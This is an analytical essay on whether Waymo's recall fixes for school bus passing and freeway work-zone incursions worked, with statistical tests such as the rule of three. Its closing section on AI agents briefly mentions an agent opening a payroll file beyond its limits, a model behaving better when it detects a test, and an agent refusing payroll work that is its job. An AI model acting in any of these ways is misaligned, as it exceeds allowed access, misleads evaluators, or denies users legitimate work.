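NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 6, 2026, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later violations. Most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March, which *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the fix failed.

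### More than one cause

The November update may have fixed exactly the fault it was meant to fix. Atlanta's nine violations go back to May 2025, three months before the faulty release, and Austin's go back to August, when few cars are likely to have had it, so some of these violations must have had another cause. The January 12 violation looks different because the car stopped properly and drove on only after a person gave it the wrong answer.

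NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix doesn't by itself show that the fix failed, because the period after the fix was also much longer. If a fleet has 10 violations in the 12 weeks before a repair and 12 in the 30 weeks after it, most of the violations come after the repair even though the weekly rate has halved.

In Austin, about 15 of the 23 violations came in the 11 or so school weeks before Waymo began installing the update, and about eight came in the eight school weeks that followed. The rate fell from 1.4 a week to 1.0, which could easily be chance. If it had stayed at one a week, there would have been about 20 more violations between the end of March and early November, excluding the summer holiday, but Waymo reports no citations for that period. Something probably improved, but the timing suggests that the cause was a later change, not the update described in the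 recall report.

Citations are an odd measure for Waymo to choose, because they depend on a camera or a police officer catching the violation. Waymo found the September 22 event through its own monitoring, and the event led to no citation. The number of illegal passes Waymo has found that way since March would be more informative.

### Freeway work zones

The freeway case developed faster. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the spring and early summer. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) and Rivers cover the autumn.

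| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | One car, then five more, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix | On April 20 a Waymo safety committee began a review. It restricted freeway driving until the company had better ways to identify and respond to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes |
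| June 8 to 17 | Waymo decided on a recall, then filed the report a day after it began installing the remedy | The recall covered 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installed new software | Cars began returning to freeways on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents | Freeway rides continued |
| November 9 and 10 | Three cars entered a closure on Highway 101. Another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 | California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused freeway rides in other states |
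| November 19 | Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes | It covered 4,488 vehicles, with no full remedy yet |

Passengers seem to have waited until after June 25 for freeway rides. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the restart on July 29, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days.

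The April measures were mostly operational. They probably helped with closures that Waymo knew about, but a list of planned work doesn't help with closures missing from it. The June software was meant to recognize work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down if it had already entered one. Waymo also gave its remote workers more ways to help.

It isn't clear whether the autumn incidents had the same cause. In Phoenix, the cars had missed signs. In the Bay Area, the software had either failed to recognize the work zone or prioritized avoiding another hazard. Waymo attributes the latest incidents to unusual circumstances, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The danger to road workers is much the same whatever the cause, and the DMV based its ban on the outcome, citing "recurring incursions"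 into active work zones despite the earlier corrections.

As of November 30, Waymo's driverless cars were off freeways in every city and the company was still working on a fix. To return to freeways in California, it must prove the cars can safely handle work zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Public accounts of the ban don't include how many closures the cars would have to handle correctly, or who would count them.

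### Defining success beforehand

A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that has improved. Before the new software is released, an authority should therefore specify the behaviour that must stop, the highest acceptable rate, the number of encounters needed to test that rate, and the events that would count as failure whatever the rate. In the school bus case, the behaviour should be passing a stopped bus for any reason, because a criterion that covered only the fault in the August release would exclude the January 12 violation.

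Waymo has used a different standard, saying after the November update that its cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. It may be right. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. On January 12, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car. If robotaxis replace drivers who do this more often, children are safer. This is a good reason to let the cars keep operating while the company works on the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is fixed. A company that can correct every car at once should have to meet a higher standard than the average driver.

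### The rule of three

A week without violations is little evidence that a fix has worked unless the cars encountered stopped school buses that week. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was involved in each incident. This is the right information to request when checking a fix, but Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

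Suppose a car meets n stopped buses and commits no violations. If the true violation rate is r, and the encounters are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−r × n)

If a system still commits a violation at a rate of r per encounter, its chance of completing n encounters without one falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. If no violations occur in n encounters, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with this confidence, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. After ten such encounters, the true rate could still be about 1 in 4.

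The test is still useful after a violation, but it needs more encounters. With one violation, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,750 encounters, and with two it takes about 6,300. The authority should decide in advance whether the test may continue after a violation. Otherwise, a company could keep extending a failed test until it passed.

The acceptable rate also has to be well below the old one. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 2,000 a week, the 12 citations came from roughly 14,000 encounters over seven weeks, or about 1 in 1,200. Even if Waymo had changed nothing, 3,000 encounters would pass without a citation about one time in 13. To show that a repair had cut the rate by at least 90%, Waymo would need about 36,000 encounters without a citation, which would take 18 weeks, or half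 a school year.

On the same assumption, Waymo's cars had about 40,000 encounters during the 20 school weeks before its November 2026 statement. With no citations, the upper bound on the citation rate is about 1 in 13,000 encounters, which would be a large improvement if cameras and police were catching the same share of violations as before. If only one violation in ten leads to a citation, the upper bound on the violation rate is ten times higher, about 1 in 1,300.

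### When the opportunity disappears

Cars encounter few school buses during school holidays, so a holiday period without violations is weak evidence that a fix has worked. Waymo finished one repair on November 17, shortly before Thanksgiving and the winter break, and a repair finished in June would hardly be tested before the middle of August. If an authority closed the case after 90 days without a violation, those days could fall in a summer when the cars hardly met a school bus. The authority should instead wait for a set number of encounters, with some in the morning and some in the afternoon, because low sun and traffic differ between the two.

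A lack of violations during a ban doesn't show that a fix has worked, because the system has no opportunity to commit them. Waymo's driverless cars have presumably not entered a closed freeway lane since the November pause, because they have not been on freeways. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. It could count how often the specialist has to stop the car from entering a closure, which would provide some evidence of whether the fix works before driverless cars return. The specialist might take over before it is clear what the car would have done, so the company should also replay those moments in a simulator.

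Freeway encounters aren't independent either. Five cars failed in Phoenix in one day, and seven in the Bay Area. Since one badly marked closure can cause seven cars to fail, forty cars passing one well-marked closure correctly should count as closer to one successful test than to forty. The rule of three should therefore count different closures, with different signs, layouts and lighting. Testing three thousand closures may be impractical for freeways, so an authority might have to accept fewer real closures, add simulated ones and bring the cars back a few at a time. Once the cars are back, California's notices of noncompliance would give the authority evidence that doesn't depend on the company.

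### Testing the people who help the software

The January 12 violation shows why a test has to include remote workers. On December 3, NHTSA had asked Waymo about their role, particularly when they may send a car past a stopped bus. Waymo's response was due on January 20, eight days after a remote worker's wrong answer in Austin.

Even if helpers rarely make mistakes, their errors can put the whole system over its limit. Suppose a car asks a worker for help at one in 20 stopped buses, and the worker is wrong one time in 50. If the car always follows the answer, these mistakes alone cause a violation at one in 1,000 stopped buses.

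A company could mix recorded scenes into its workers' ordinary queue without telling them which are tests. By the rule of three, 150 correct answers in a row would rule out an error rate above 1 in 50. The scenes should include buses partly hidden by traffic and buses that other drivers are ignoring, since four human drivers had already passed the bus before the worker in Michigan answered. The company could also ask workers to mark the position of the stop arm on the screen, because they may look more carefully than if they only have to press "No".

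The company could also limit the harm from a wrong answer, for example by keeping the car stopped if its own cameras detect an extended stop arm. But cameras are sometimes wrong too, and a car that no person can overrule might stay behind a broken-down bus for an hour.

### Watching for new errors

The school bus fault was itself a side effect of an update. A repair can cause trouble in the same way.

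Waymo's correction prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. That is clearly right when children are crossing in front of the bus, but if the software mistakes a parked, empty bus for an active one, the car might block an ambulance. The June freeway update gave work zones more weight relative to other hazards, so it would be sensible to check whether cars had started to brake suddenly for stray cones or become worse at avoiding debris.

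The authority should list the likely side effects beforehand and count them alongside the original violation. The company can also replay old incidents on each new version, including incidents that earlier updates corrected. If the next release changes the software that detects buses, the count of clean encounters should start again, or the company should at least have to show why the older encounters still apply. The rule of three is difficult to use for companies that update often, because they may never complete a long test on a single version. They can reduce this problem by changing the relevant software as little as possible during the test.

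### Quick fixes and recalls

The safety researcher Phil Koopman thinks Waymo relies too much on quick fixes. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June freeway recall, lists three problems that came back after Waymo thought it had dealt with them: school buses, work zones and flooded roads. The flooding fault led to a recall in May 2026. On faster roads, cars might slow down but not stop for water too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Koopman also notes that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, though he accepts that this doesn't prove the stories caused them. He asks why anyone should trust the next quick fix, and how many others Waymo has made without a recall.

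Waymo presents the same recalls as evidence that its process works. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The company described its November 2026 recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety.

Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case of the school bus fault, its engineers found the cause within weeks, and it installed the fix before filing the recall. It also restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix cluster, and again the day after the Bay Area cluster. A company that never recalled its software might have better software, or it might be looking less carefully.

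Waymo seems weak at checking its repairs, even when it has found and admitted the fault. Its school bus report mentions "successful validation" without describing the tests or their results. The autumn freeway incidents, which happened after Koopman wrote, strengthen his case because the remedy this time was a full software update that had taken weeks.

Knowing how many repairs worked would settle the argument. Three failures would be a good result for 100 quick fixes but a terrible one for five. Outsiders mostly hear about the failures, so the public record probably makes Waymo's repairs look worse than they are. The company could answer Koopman by publishing a list of its safety fixes, with the number of encounters and violations before and after each one.

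Quick fixes are still often the right choice at first. When a car might hit a child, installing a partial correction tonight is better than waiting a month for a complete one. But it is a mistake to treat the partial correction as the final repair. The authority could keep the case open, along with any restriction it had imposed under the action ladder, until the company met the agreed criteria.

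### Repairs to chatbots and agents

Developers rarely do anything like a recall when they update chatbots and agents. When a developer corrects a model that invents citations, it usually doesn't have to file a public report with the date of the first known case, the cause and the remedy, so outsiders can't reconstruct the repair as they can for Waymo's school bus fault. Even a customer whose agent opened a payroll file may not learn that the developer has changed the model, or that other customers had the same problem.

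A fix may also miss some copies of a model. Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them, but a business may keep using an older version of a model because its software depends on that version. If people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot replace the copies on their computers. A report on the fix should therefore include how many users still have the old version.

AI developers can test a fix much faster than Waymo, which has to wait for its cars to encounter school buses. A developer can run an agent through 3,000 simulated tasks in an afternoon. In the earlier payroll example, the developer could replay each of the 40 cases it found 75 times on the corrected model, for a total of 3,000 runs. If the agent stayed within its limits in every run, that would be strong evidence about those 40 situations and much weaker evidence about others. The model might also behave better because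 it detected the test. The developer would still need to search the logs of real tasks after the update, counting only tasks in which the agent could have reached a forbidden file.

If the fix requires an agent to ask for permission before opening payroll files, a manager who gets fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading. The business can test for this by adding a few requests that nobody should approve. It should also check that the agent hasn't become so cautious that it refuses to open the payroll file even when running the payroll is its job.
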